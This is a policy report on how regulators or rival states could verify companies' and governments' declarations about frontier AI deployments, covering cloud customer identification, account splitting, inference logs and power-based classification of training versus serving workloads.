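# Verifying declared deployments of frontier AI models: customer records, inference logs, workload classification and hardware attestation

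## What a deployment declaration says and what checking it involves

In this report, a deployment declaration is a statement by a company or a state about which frontier artificial intelligence (AI) models it runs, on which computers, for whom and for what purposes. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose systems of their day. Verification means that another party checks whether the statement is true. That party may be a regulator, a paid auditor or, in the hardest case, a rival government that expects deception and that the declaring side will not trust with its secrets.

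The case for such checks resembles the case for arms control inspections. A state that limits its own use of AI may lose ground to a rival that only pretends to do the same. The RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore argues that states may refuse such limits unless they can check on each other. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief from the UN Scientific Advisory Board, says that a verifier might test claims about how a model is used, among others, and that self-reporting does not replace outside oversight.

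There is no public record of two states checking each other's AI deployments in this way. The existing work consists of proposals, a smaller number of laboratory experiments, and some commercial tools that companies built for other reasons, such as protecting customers' data in the cloud. A method that works in a laboratory may fail against a government that wants to defeat it.

The literature uses two terms from computer security throughout. The prover is the party that makes the declaration and runs the computers. It may be a company, or a government that is responsible for the companies on its territory. The verifier is the party that checks the declaration. In a treaty between two states, each would normally be both prover and verifier.

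### From the chip to the person using the model

In training, thousands of AI chips (processors built for this work, such as data-centre GPUs) spend weeks or months adjusting a model's internal numbers, called weights, until the model handles its training data well. In inference, chips use the finished model's weights to compute an answer to each request. Fine-tuning is a shorter round of training that changes an existing model's behaviour. Deployment consists mostly of inference, but the same chips can do all three jobs, and an operator can switch between them without moving any machines.

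Several firms usually stand between the chip and the person who reads the model's answer, and each holds a different part of the evidence. For example, when a doctor dictates notes into a hospital app, the app's maker sends the text to a model developer through an API, a connection that lets one program send requests to another. The developer runs its model on chips rented from a cloud provider, which may lease them from another firm.

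| Actor | Evidence it usually holds | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Chip owner | Purchase records, serial numbers, locations, power use | What the chips compute, if it leases them out |
| Cloud provider | Customer accounts, contracts, payments, hours of chip time, volume of network traffic | The content of a customer's computing, above all if the customer encrypts it |
| Model developer | Weights, software, requests and answers, the account behind each request | The people behind a business account, and what they do with the answers |
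| Application company | Its own users' accounts, the design and purpose of its product | Whether the developer really runs the model it advertises |
| End user | The actual purpose, and what happened after the answer arrived | Nearly everything above |

One company can fill several of the roles in these rows. A developer that owns its data centres and sells its own app holds almost all the evidence, so its records are easy to collect but also easier to falsify, because no other company's records have to match them. When the roles are split among several companies, the verifier can compare their records, but the end users may be two or three contracts away from the party that signed the declaration.

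None of these actors has much reason to open its records to inspection. Harack (2026) notes in *AI Verification* that states fear exposing weaknesses in their industrial and military systems, while companies fear revealing the insights that keep them ahead of competitors. To assign blame when a customer breaks the rules on rented chips, a foreign verifier also has to decide whether the cloud provider knew, and whether its government knew. Baker and colleagues suggest reporting duties, reasoning that a provider or host government should normally notice a violation on its own machines before a foreigner does, so failing to report it would count as a sign of complicity. This inference seems reasonable for a large hidden training run but is much weaker for a forbidden use, because a provider that rents out encrypted machines may have seen nothing.

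### An invented declaration

The following example is invented, and it serves from here on as a common test case. An operator declares that:

- it has 200,000 AI chips, all in data centres that the verifier knows about;
- 70% of the chips' time goes to serving one model to customers, who send about 10 billion requests a day;
- 20% goes to the operator's own research, and 10% to other work;
- it has identified all of its customers;
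- none of them uses the model to select military targets.

In one day, 200,000 chips provide 4.8 million chip-hours. Serving customers would take 70% of these (3.36 million), research 20% (960,000) and other work 10% (480,000). These shares do not show which chips do which work, because 70% could mean 140,000 chips serving customers all day or all 200,000 serving them for 16.8 hours each. Requests arrive at about 116,000 a second, too many for any staff of inspectors to read.

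The small shares deserve as much attention as the large one. Baker and colleagues call computing "large-scale" when it occupies thousands of high-end chips for several months, roughly the scale at which they think verification between states is practical. "Other work" in the example equals 20,000 chips running full time. Even 1% of the declared capacity is 2,000 chips, so a verifier who accounted for 99% of the operator's computing could still miss a large-scale workload.

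A real declaration would need extensive material to support these five lines. Baker and colleagues propose that operators declare ownership of large clusters (groups of connected chips) separately from their use. The declaration of use would cover weights, training code, training data and usage data, along with technical records such as intermediate results and how heavily the hardware was used. They want verifiers to test all of this with technology that doesn't let them read it, because the weights alone are among the most valuable things an AI company owns.

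The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) shows what a declaration clause could look like. It would have operators declare the workloads their chips run (a workload is any job that occupies a set of chips), and inspectors would rerun declared workloads to check the declarations. The treaty is mainly concerned with whether chips secretly train dangerous models, a narrower matter than whom a finished model serves. The preprint *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests a declaration for a single chip. The declared activities were reading prompts, generating answers and standing idle, and the verifier had to detect any other activity from the electric current the chip drew.

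A prover can keep much of the supporting material and give the verifier only a hash of it. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. The same file always gives the same string, changing one character gives a different string, and in practice nobody can construct a second file that matches. If the verifier later asks for the file, it can compute the hash again and see whether the prover has altered anything. A hash handed over for this purpose is called a commitment. The prover normally mixes a random value into the file before hashing it, so that the verifier cannot identify short contents by guessing. A commitment fixes what the prover said and when, but the prover can commit to a fabricated record as easily as to an honest one. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) therefore separates capturing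 hashed evidence, replaying the computation behind it, and judging whether that computation was allowed. The device it describes does only the capturing.

### Five questions

To check the invented declaration a verifier has to answer five questions, and the operator can lie in a different way on each.

- **Whom does the operator serve?** A customer on the list may be a shell company, or a reseller whose own clients appear nowhere.
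- **Which model runs?** The operator may serve an altered or more dangerous model under the declared name.
- **What kind of computing is it?** A forbidden training run may sit inside the research share, or inside the share that supposedly serves customers.
- **For what purpose?** A properly identified customer may put the declared model to a forbidden use.
- **Did the operator leave anything out?** There may be unreported jobs on the 200,000 chips, or more chips elsewhere.

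Baker and colleagues divide the problem differently, and their division has become a common reference point. Cankaya and colleagues, for instance, state which of its parts their device addresses. Baker and colleagues adapted the division from a framework of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, and checked their findings in 18 expert interviews. They first separate declared from undeclared use of computing.

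A verifier has to establish that declared use is both accurately reported and compliant. A declaration may be inaccurate because the chips did not do what the operator claims. An accurate declaration can also describe something that breaks the rules, as when an operator reports a deployment that lacks a required approval and hopes that nobody notices.

Undeclared use can run on declared chips, during hours that the operator attributes to something else or does not report. It can also run on chips the verifier doesn't know about, either in an unreported part of a known data centre or at a secret site. The main merit of the scheme is its logical completeness. If declared use is accurate and compliant, and there is no undeclared use of either kind, then all large-scale use complies.

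In these terms, the questions about customers, model and kind of computing are mostly tests of accuracy. The question of purpose belongs mainly to compliance, and the question about omissions covers both forms of undeclared use. The customer question fits less well, because Baker and colleagues wrote their framework for rules on models, data and code, and a customer's identity is none of these. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, considers rules that would reserve sensitive requests for particular users, but it treats the system for authenticating those users as outside its scope. Both works therefore leave much of the customer question open, which is a minor gap for a declaration about training but a major one for a declaration about deployment, which depends on the answer.

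A narrower declaration needs fewer checks. An operator that claims only to have served a certain model to a certain hospital can prove it without giving the verifier access to the rest of its data centre. The invented declaration contains the words "all" and "none", so the verifier must look everywhere.

### Why use is harder to check than a chip count

Because chips are physical objects, inspectors can find them, read their serial numbers and come back the next month to see whether they are still there. Satellite pictures give a rough idea of a data centre's size, even without the owner's consent. If an owner declares too few chips, the undeclared ones still exist for inspectors to find.

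A false declaration of how a model was used may leave no physical evidence to contradict it. Suppose a hospital administrator and an army officer each ask the model to summarise a long report and rank its items by urgency. The weights are identical and the chips do the same arithmetic in both cases, and the chips' memory is then reused for the next request. Harack and colleagues describe computation as universal and fungible, meaning that any suitable chip could have performed a given calculation, and nobody can tell afterwards from the hardware alone which one did, or for whom. Cankaya and colleagues similarly note that computing power lends itself to both peaceful and military use far more than fissile material does. A verifier can check a declared chip count by inspecting the chips, but checking past use depends on records, which the operator will have made unless somebody arranged otherwise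 in advance.

Even a perfect record of requests and answers may not show what the requests were for. Harack and colleagues give the example of a computer security specialist and a criminal hacker who send a model the same question. Neither the model nor someone reading the log can tell from the question which of them sent it. Distinguishing the two cases requires evidence of who asked and what happened next, which the application company and the end user hold.

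The word "none" adds another difficulty, because proving absence takes a large amount of evidence of many kinds, whereas a state can prove that it has a capability by using it. According to Harack and colleagues, verifiers concentrate on declared sites and activities, where the claims are concrete, and search separately for omissions. They also use the fact that computing power is finite, so every chip-hour with a confirmed use is unavailable for anything hidden. This method helps to detect omissions, because the total is limited to 4.8 million chip-hours a day. It does little to establish purpose, because selecting a target might take a handful of requests among 10 billion, all within the share that the operator truthfully declared as serving customers.

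Opinions differ on how far a declared purpose can be verified. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists use in a particular industry, such as healthcare, finance or the military, among the things a verifier could check, but offers no method specific to it. Harack thinks a state could credibly show that its civilian computing serves civilian ends. The Oxford report on which he is lead author is stricter, excluding agreements that concern only intentions and covering only claims with observable consequences. The stricter view seems the right starting point. A claim such as "None of our customers selects military targets" can be checked only to the extent that the parties can translate it into things that leave traces, such as which organisations hold accounts, what kinds of data they send, and which other systems receive the answers.

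### A prover that cheats when it expects to get away with it

How good a check has to be depends on how the verifier expects the prover to behave. If the verifier assumes an honest prover, the check only needs to protect against mistakes. If the verifier assumes the prover will cheat whatever the consequences, it needs enforcement more than evidence. Harack and colleagues plan for a case between these, a prover that joins the agreement and cooperates with its procedures while looking for ways around them. They call it a "covert adversary", a term from the cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell for a prover that cheats whenever it expects to escape detection and otherwise keeps the rules.

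Let *p* be the chance that the verifier detects a violation, *G* the prover's gain from a violation that stays hidden, and *L* its loss if the verifier finds out. The prover expects to gain from cheating if (1 − *p*) × *G* is greater than *p* × *L*, which means *p* is below *G* / (*G* + *L*). If gain and loss are equal, a detection chance just above 50% is enough to deter. If the gain is nine times the loss, the verifier needs more than 90%. The detection chance required therefore differs between agreements, and it rises with the value of the forbidden use to the prover. Deterrence also depends on the prover's own estimate of *p*, so a good check will not deter a prover that underrates it, and a poor check may work until the prover learns how poor it is.

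A covert adversary also picks the easiest route. Baker and colleagues conclude that the chance of detecting a violation is roughly the chance at the weakest part of the regime. If the operator in the example faces excellent checks on its model and logs but almost none on its customers, it will cheat through a customer. As an exception, they note that a prover might combine several small violations, on declared chips and at a hidden site, each too small to trigger a check. One remedy they mention is to set each part's threshold at half the threshold for the whole.

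The model leaves out some cases, including refusals and honest mistakes. A prover may refuse an inspection, which Baker and colleagues would treat as a presumed violation, as inspectors do in nuclear non-proliferation. Kimpson describes an operator that honestly declares three kinds of work, but the inspectors mistakenly record reference measurements for only one of them, so the monitor raises alarms on permitted work. Because an alarm can come from a mistake, Baker and colleagues propose a graduated response, which starts with a request for clarification and goes on to focused investigations, more intrusive checks, temporary pauses of a cluster and partial penalties.

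Laboratory tests rarely include a full covert adversary. In Kimpson's experiment, the operator controls the software on the chip and tries five ways of disguising forbidden training, but cannot tamper with the sensor and does not tune the disguises against the detector. A state with months to prepare and its own copy of the detector would tune them. A detection rate from such an experiment is evidence about the disguises tried, but does not by itself establish the *p* that a rival government would have to rely on.

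## Identifying the customers: what cloud and API records show

The operator in the invented declaration claims to have identified all of its customers. A verifier testing this claim would start with the files that the operator and its suppliers keep on each account. Banks have long kept such files under know-your-customer (KYC) rules, which require them to identify clients and report suspicious dealings to the government. Researchers and the US Commerce Department have proposed similar rules for companies that rent out computing power. Most of these proposals cover customers who rent chips, but a deployment declaration mostly covers customers who buy a finished model's answers, and their accounts look quite different.

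### Renting chips and buying answers

In infrastructure as a service, a cloud provider rents out chips and customers run their own software on them. To bill customers, the provider has to know how many chips each one has, of which type, for how many hours, and how the network connects them. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* that providers could use this information to keep records for regulators without reading customers' data. They accept that a provider cannot learn finer details, such as which data went into training a model, unless it sees the customer's code and files.

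An API customer gets answers from a model that the developer runs, rather than access to a machine. Heim and colleagues exclude services that sell access to ready-made models from their definition of a compute provider, but they add that the same measures could help if a government wanted to regulate those services.

The difference matters for any rule that applies only above a certain amount of computing. In the invented declaration, 3.36 million chip-hours a day serve 10 billion requests, so an average request takes about 1.2 seconds of one chip's time. A customer who sends 100,000 requests a day uses about 34 chip-hours, or 1.4 chips running around the clock. Keeping 1,000 chips busy would take about 71 million requests a day. A threshold set to catch large rentals would therefore not cover an army office that uses the API to rank targets.

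Developers who want to check API customers need some other trigger, such as the capability a customer requests. By 2026, some developers required an identity check before giving an account access to their models' cyber or biology capabilities. This focuses checks where a misused answer could do the most harm, but does not cover accounts that ask only for ordinary work, such as ranking the items in a long report by urgency.

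### What a provider would ask, and when

Egan and Heim (2023) made the most developed early proposal for overseeing chip rental in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. They wanted the US government to require cloud providers to check any customer whose total computing passed a threshold. They suggested setting it at about the amount used to train GPT-4, then among the most capable models. Training GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million, so the checks would have applied to a handful of customers. The paper covers only model development and leaves large-scale inference as a possible subject for later policy.

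Under Egan and Heim's procedure, the provider can check customers who place large orders before signing the contract, since these orders usually go through a sales team. If a customer's needs are uncertain, the provider converts the chip-hours it already counts for billing into a total number of arithmetic operations and sets warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer who reaches the threshold without having passed the check loses access. Egan and Heim note that developing a model can take two to four times the computing of the final training run, so a customer may cross the threshold with a final run a quarter to half that size.

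In January 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that administers US export controls, proposed a regulation based on part of this idea in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). The proposal was aimed mainly at foreign hackers who rent American servers. It set no minimum size, so it covered even free trial accounts.

| | Egan and Heim's scheme | The bureau's proposed rule |
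|---|---|---|
| Whose identity the provider checks | Any customer above a threshold of computing | Foreign customers of any size |
| Company details | Name, proof of incorporation, registered office, directors, tax number | Name, address, email, telephone |
| Owners | Name, birth date, nationality, home address, government ID number | The same details as for the account holder, with no national ID number |
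| Payment and location | Unclear funding and suspicious internet addresses count as risk signs | Means and source of payment, and internet addresses used to reach the account |
| Stated purpose | A general description | Not among the minimum data |
| What goes to the government | Customers who fit a "high-risk" profile | Foreign customers' training runs for large models that could aid cyberattacks |

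Both documents define a beneficial owner as anyone who exercises substantial control over a company or holds at least 25% of it. The 25% threshold is easy to apply but also easy to avoid. If five partners hold 20% each, none of them meets it, so the provider would have to work out who exercises control, and the bureau was still asking for comments on what "substantial control" should mean.

Under the proposed rule, each provider would write its own identification programme and choose its own methods, as long as these led to a "reasonable belief" about who the customer was. The programme would have to state what happens when a check fails, for instance whether the provider refuses the account or monitors it more closely in the meantime. Providers would keep the records for two years after an account was last used or closed. Each year they would certify the programme to the department and report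 how often they had failed to verify a foreign customer.

That yearly failure rate would be useful to a verifier, because a rate of zero would mean that the provider either checks identities very carefully or does not check them. Cloud companies told the department that they had no uniform set of data for opening an account and normally required only an email address and a means of payment.

### Where the law stands

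The bureau's rule appears never to have taken effect. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the online AI policy archive AGORA, listed it as proposed and not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. By then the rule had lost part of its legal basis. The identity checks on direct customers rested on an executive order of January 2021, but the AI training reports and the duties of foreign resellers rested on Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which a new order revoked in January 2025. It is unclear whether the department still intends to finish the rule.

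The 2023 order told the department to propose a rule requiring identity checks by providers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) overstates the order's effect when it says that the order imposed the checks and so set a working precedent. The order has not yet produced evidence of how many disguised customers such checks would catch.

US export law has a related gap. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, but Egan and Heim observed in 2023 that a Chinese company could still rent such chips over the internet. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), the export regulations still did not directly cover cloud access in July 2026. The bureau can attach conditions on cloud use to a chip export licence. It has also warned that Americans may need a licence to help train AI models if they know that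 the work supports weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence for companies based in countries under a US arms embargo. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill before Congress, would let the bureau regulate remote access where national security or foreign policy is at risk.

The bureau's cloud rule is separate from a draft rule that would have required US approval to export AI chips anywhere in the world. The Commerce Department withdrew that draft in March 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits*, 2026).

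Egan and Heim argued against simply banning cloud access for Chinese customers. They said rented computing is easier to control than exported chips, because a provider can cut off a customer within the hour and always knows how much each one is using, while a seller loses control of a chip once it is exported. They also said a ban would push customers towards providers that share no information with the US government. The argument seems sound as long as the provider knows who the customer is.

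### How a correct record can mislead

Most evasion does not need a forged document, because a front company is usually a properly registered company with a real bank account and a real director. Every entry in the provider's file may be true even though the company is buying for somebody else. Avellar and Grunewald propose that, in high-risk cases, chip exporters collect the ownership structure and the names of executives and large shareholders, then run them through commercial software that searches corporate filings for links to sanctioned organisations. They rate this as moderately effective, meaning that a sophisticated buyer can still get around it, but the rating is their own judgement and is not based on a test. They identify the software's data as the weak point, since a search cannot find links that are missing from the filings.

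Identifying customers is harder when the declaration comes from a rival government. Egan and Heim would have providers check a customer's papers against domestic and foreign government registries, which is sensible when the registry and the customer are independent of each other. But a government making a declaration controls its own registry, so it can create a company with a flawless history and then confirm that history to a foreign inspector. Records held abroad, such as those of a foreign bank or parent company, would be better evidence, though many domestic customers will have none.

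Staged evidence of this sort features in a criminal case about chip sales. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro, including an executive and a senior employee, with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, as Avellar and Grunewald summarise it, the scheme replaced equipment that had already gone to China with non-working replica servers bearing manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the local law firm during an inspection. These are allegations about physical servers, not cloud accounts, but they are a fair guide to how much effort a determined buyer will make to get past a single inspection.

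A reseller buys computing in bulk and sells it on, so the provider's file correctly names the reseller but contains nothing about the people using the machines. The bureau's rule would have required American providers to deal only with foreign resellers that ran their own identification programmes. A provider would have had to hand over a reseller's programme within ten days of a request, and to end the relationship within 30 days of evidence that the reseller was not following it. The reseller would then do the checking, although it earns money from the sale and may be outside the verifier's reach. The department could not estimate the number of foreign resellers, because only the providers know it.

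The rule also did not cover foreign subsidiaries of American providers, because commenters had argued that including them would exceed the president's order. A customer could have avoided the checks by buying from a provider's overseas subsidiary. Providers would have collected basic details from everyone but verified only foreigners, so a foreign buyer who passed as American would have escaped verification. The department asked for comments on whether the basic details were enough to tell foreign customers from American ones.

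The simplest way to disguise who is using an API is to share an account. A consultancy may let five clients use an account in its own name, or an app may forward its users' requests under a single key. In both cases the developer has correctly verified the account holder but still does not know who is asking. One customer sometimes also hides behind many accounts. A competitor could use them for distillation, which means training its own model on another company's answers. If it spread the collection over 1,000 accounts that each sent 1,000 requests a day, it would have 30 million answers in a month. At the invented operator's rates, this would occupy about 14 chips and make up 0.01% of the traffic. In 2026 accusers in the United States alleged that Chinese firms had copied the outputs of American models through disguised accounts, and China denied it.

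### Ten thousand chips in twenty accounts

US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, and customers responded by breaking large sums into smaller ones. Doing this to avoid the reports is now itself a crime in the US. Egan and Heim expected customers to split their computing use in the same way.

Suppose a customer wants 10,000 chips, and providers must check identities only for accounts above 1,000 chips. The customer opens 20 accounts of 500 chips each, four at each of five providers, and no account triggers a check. A verifier can calculate how much computing this hides with the formula Avellar and Grunewald give for auditing cloud providers, which multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the share of that speed in use, and the time. If each chip can perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second and runs at 40% of that for 90 days, the result depends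 on whose records the verifier sees.

| Records available | Chips | Operations in 90 days | Above 1,000 chips? | Above 10<sup>25</sup> operations? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One account | 500 | 1.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> | No | No |
| One provider's four accounts, linked | 2,000 | 6.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> | Yes | No |
| All 20 accounts, pooled | 10,000 | 3.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | Yes | Yes |

The last column uses the training compute threshold above which, as Ansari notes, the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities. Each provider could have caught the customer on the number of chips by linking four of its own accounts, but only the pooled records show the total. More generally, Ansari points out that each company's billing data covers only its own services, so a customer can divide its work among providers or countries.

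Egan and Heim thought such splitting would be rare, because training works best on one large cluster with fast connections and because they expected customers to be either far below the threshold or far above it. This reasoning is sound for a single training run, though methods for training across distant sites weaken it. It doesn't hold for deployment, because separate copies of a model can answer separate requests without exchanging data. As long as a copy fits within a group, 20 groups of 500 chips can serve customers about as well as one group of 10,000, so an operator that wanted to hide a deployment could split it with little loss of performance.

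Pooling works only if the accounts have something in common. Comparing owners and payment sources would link 20 front companies at once if one person owned them all or one bank account paid their bills, but with separate owners and banks they would look like 20 unrelated tenants. The remaining clues would be patterns, such as 20 new customers each hiring exactly 500 chips in the same week. Some honest start-ups would match that pattern too, so it could justify questions but not a finding.

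The staff time for the checks would be modest. The Commerce Department estimated that a provider would need 20 minutes to identify and verify a customer and file the record, or less than seven hours for all 20 accounts, although tracing owners through several countries would take far longer. It estimated that the whole rule would cost between $270,672 and $171.7 million. The range is wide because the low figure assumed about 25 affected providers, while the high one added all 1,812 American firms classed as telecommunications resellers, in case they all resold cloud computing too. Checks of this kind can become expensive once they are routine. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial companies spent $40.7 billion in the US in 2022 on complying with rules against financial crime.

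The larger problem is that each provider would see who rents from its competitors and how much, and American antitrust law may forbid rivals from sharing that information. Egan and Heim recommend that the government publish guidance on this. They also mention private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two parties find the entries their lists share without revealing the rest. It would hide the unmatched customers, but it would not make five providers in two rival countries willing to take part. Customer privacy raises separate problems.

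Linking accounts counters splitting better than lowering the threshold, though a lower threshold would be simpler. If the duty applied from 500 chips, all 20 accounts would need a check even without pooling, but the customer could then open 40 accounts of 250 chips each. A provider can begin by linking accounts among its own customers.

### Auditing the list

Banks kept customer files for years before they kept them honestly. Egan and Heim recount that American banks largely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 to 1985, when nobody enforced them. Reporting rose sharply after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston, but customers also became more evasive. Avellar and Grunewald therefore propose audits of the customer checks themselves. For chip exporters, accredited auditors would file a report on each large customer, and software would compare those reports with licences and shipping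 records to find customers with missing reports. For cloud providers, an auditor could compare customers' combined use with the total hours billed.

A verifier of the invented declaration could also draw accounts at random and investigate each one thoroughly. If 1% of the accounts are fronts and investigators recognise every front they examine, a sample of 300 gives about a 95% chance of detecting at least one. If they recognise only one front in five, the chance drops to about 45%, which is below the 50% needed to deter an operator whose gain from cheating equals its loss from exposure. If only one of a million accounts is a front, a sample of 300 will include it only 0.03% of the time. Random checks can therefore give reasonable confidence that fronts are not common. They are close to useless against one well-prepared customer, so they provide little support for the claim that *none* of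 the customers selects military targets.

A verifier could target its checks better by concentrating on accounts that opened recently, pay in unusual ways or use far more than their business seems to need. Avellar and Grunewald suggest comparing each customer's declared use with its line of business, to flag, for example, unusually high use by a biology laboratory. They rate this check as weak on its own, because a buyer can set up or acquire a company whose business explains the use.

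### Computing without a customer

Customer records cover only the computing that an operator sells. In the hypothetical declaration, research and other work together occupy the equivalent of 60,000 chips. If the operator does this work for itself, there is no contract, invoice or account to inspect. A government laboratory with its own cluster may have no customers. Ansari names on-premises computing and the lack of pooling as the main gaps in monitoring through provider records.

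Heim and colleagues would close part of this gap by treating a company's internal use as a sale, so that a developer could not escape the rules by declaring itself its own supplier. Egan and Heim likewise suggest that large technology companies keep records of their internal computing. This makes sense when a regulator can punish the company. Between rival states, however, the prover would write both sides of the record, with no outside payment or counterparty to check it against.

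Even perfect identification of a customer does not show what the customer is using the chips for. A defence ministry may rent them to forecast fuel prices, and a hospital group may have a research contract with the army. Egan and Heim acknowledge that providers can ask customers to state their intended use but will find the answers hard to verify. They suggest starting with information providers already have, such as the type of cluster, its networking and the chip-hours used, which tend to differ between training a model and running one.

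## Telling training from inference and other work in a data centre

The invented declaration divides the operator's computing into 70% for serving customers, 20% for research and 10% for other work. A verifier who isn't allowed to read the operator's code or data has to check these shares using outside signals, such as the power the chips draw. Researchers call this workload classification.

### Signals that reveal no code or data

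A cloud provider has billing records, which customers can hardly falsify because the provider allocates the machines. It also has access to technical readings, which Heim and colleagues list. Some cover a whole cluster, such as its power draw and the traffic between machines. Others cover a single machine, such as how busy its chips are and how fast data moves to and from their memory. Customers could distort both kinds of reading, though doing so would probably slow their workloads. Interviews with six commercial providers indicated that companies often collect such data already to optimise their services.

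These signals differ between kinds of work because the arithmetic differs. A training step has three parts: a forward pass, which computes the model's predictions; a backward pass, which computes how each weight contributed to the errors; and an optimizer update, which changes the weights. Serving a model needs only forward passes. According to *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026), the backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so training on a text uses roughly three times as much energy as running the model on it.

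In a large training run, thousands of chips work on the same step and must exchange results before any can start the next. The whole cluster therefore alternates, about once a second, between computing at high power and communicating at lower power. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, describe fast connections between chips as a key requirement for training the most advanced models.

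Chips serving a model do not work in step like this. *From Servers to Sites* (2026) describes chips that shift rapidly between computing intensively to read prompts, using less power to generate answers, and standing idle. Requests also tend to arrive in bursts, which, according to *AI Load Dynamics* (2025), can swing a chip between idle and nearly full power.

| Signal | Training a large model | Serving a model |
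|---|---|---|
| Chips and duration | Thousands of chips on one job for weeks or months | Many separate copies on smaller groups of chips, for as long as customers send requests |
| Power | A regular swing, about once a second, across the cluster | Irregular, and higher or lower with demand |
| Traffic between chips | Heavy, in a repeating pattern | Mostly within the group of chips that holds one copy |
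| Traffic with the outside | Little during the run | Requests in and answers out all day |
| Processor use | High and fairly constant | Varies with the number and length of requests |

Scientific computing is harder to characterise. A weather simulation, for example, also computes a step and then exchanges results between machines, so it can have a regular beat. Ansari notes that power readings alone cannot separate AI training from climate or molecular simulations, and mentions another clue, the share of a chip's instructions that multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total. AI work consists largely of such instructions.

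### What the experiments measured

The best-known data come from the MIT Supercloud, a research cluster. In *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022), Tang, Chen and colleagues ran and labelled 3,430 jobs and recorded seven kinds of reading from the chips, including power, temperature and memory use. They then tested whether software could use 60 seconds of readings to tell 26 types of neural network apart. Their best method was right 93% of the time on readings from the middle of a job, but only 82% of the time on readings from the first minute, possibly because many jobs begin by loading data in much the same way.

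Heim and colleagues cite a later study that used the same data and reached 95% across ten model designs. Ansari describes this figure as accuracy in identifying AI training, but every labelled job in the dataset was a training job. The 95% measures how well software distinguishes types of model, and is no evidence that it can tell training from serving.

Heim and colleagues concluded in 2024 that providers could probably detect large-scale training and inference with data they already had. They were cautious about laboratory results, partly because the researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves on a few types of hardware. They also thought even a 5% error rate might be too high if each false alarm led to a report to a regulator. They suggested that providers ask customers to declare large jobs, check the declarations against an automatic classification, and investigate when it is uncertain.

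In April 2026 Ansari found that nobody had systematically tested classifiers against deliberate evasion, or published false-alarm rates for detecting training from power use. Three later studies have begun to fill these gaps: Rahman and Tajdari's, Gargiulo and Kulp's *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), and Kimpson, Baker and Graham's *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026).

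| | Rahman and Tajdari | Gargiulo and Kulp | Kimpson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | Nine readings that the chip reports about itself, once a second | Electric current into the chip, 10 million samples a second | Power draw of a whole facility, 20 samples a second |
| Data | 1,404 runs on nine types of chip | 1,610 recordings from one chip | Simulated |
| Main result | 98.2% accuracy, with 3.1% false alarms | 97% accuracy on models the classifier had not seen | At least 96% of undisguised training runs found, with 1% false alarms |
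| Hardest disguise | 43–87% detected | 48–88% detected, or 98–100% with an extra rule | 27% of five-minute windows detected, but 87% of runs within a day |

Rahman and Tajdari's collection is the most varied, with training, language-model serving, image generation, cryptocurrency mining, video rendering and physics simulations. A classifier built on data from one consumer chip often did worse than chance on data-centre chips, but one built on data from eight types of chip was over 99% accurate on undisguised work on the ninth. A verifier would therefore need recordings from a range of hardware, though not necessarily from every type of chip it inspects.

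Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200, a data-centre chip, and made five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. They found that the optimizer update made training especially recognisable. The speed of the chip's memory limits this step, so the chip's arithmetic units do little work during it. All their training recordings contained at least one complete update, but in a real run an operator might group many passes before each update, and a five-second recording could miss it.

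### Following the beat of a whole data centre

Kimpson and colleagues studied power meters that a verifier could realistically install, on the supply to a building or a row of machines. They used simulated data because measurements of whole facilities are proprietary. They based their model of power use during training on published measurements, but they built the one for serving themselves and have not checked it against recordings.

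Seen through such a meter, the beat of training is a narrow peak in the frequency spectrum, at around one cycle a second. The peak drifts when a slow or overheated chip delays the steps. One test that looked for a fixed frequency found 98% of runs with a steady beat but only 59% once the beat drifted slightly. Kimpson and colleagues therefore used a method from sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy that follows a moving signal. They cut five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames and searched for the path through the frames with the highest score:

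*V* = (*L* − *S*) / 36

*L* sums, over all frames, the logarithm of the signal strength at the path's frequency relative to the median of the searched band. *S* counts the 0.0625 Hz steps the path takes between frames. A training run scores high because it keeps a strong signal at a slowly changing frequency. Serving produces strong signals at scattered frequencies, and a path that jumps between them loses a point for every step. The alarm threshold was a score of about 0.91, and one simulated serving workload scored 0.73.

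The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%, which would make many ordinary building meters too slow.

### How an operator can disguise training

An operator who controls the chip's software can forge the readings, for example by replaying a recording of a day of honest serving while the chip trains a model. Rahman and Tajdari therefore state that their results hold only if the operator cannot tamper with the readings, which would require protected hardware and signed reports from the chip. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) looks for signals that would still help when the verifier trusts neither the chip nor its host computer. A verifier can avoid forged readings by using its own probe or meter, but it has to install the device in the operator's building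 and keep it secure there.

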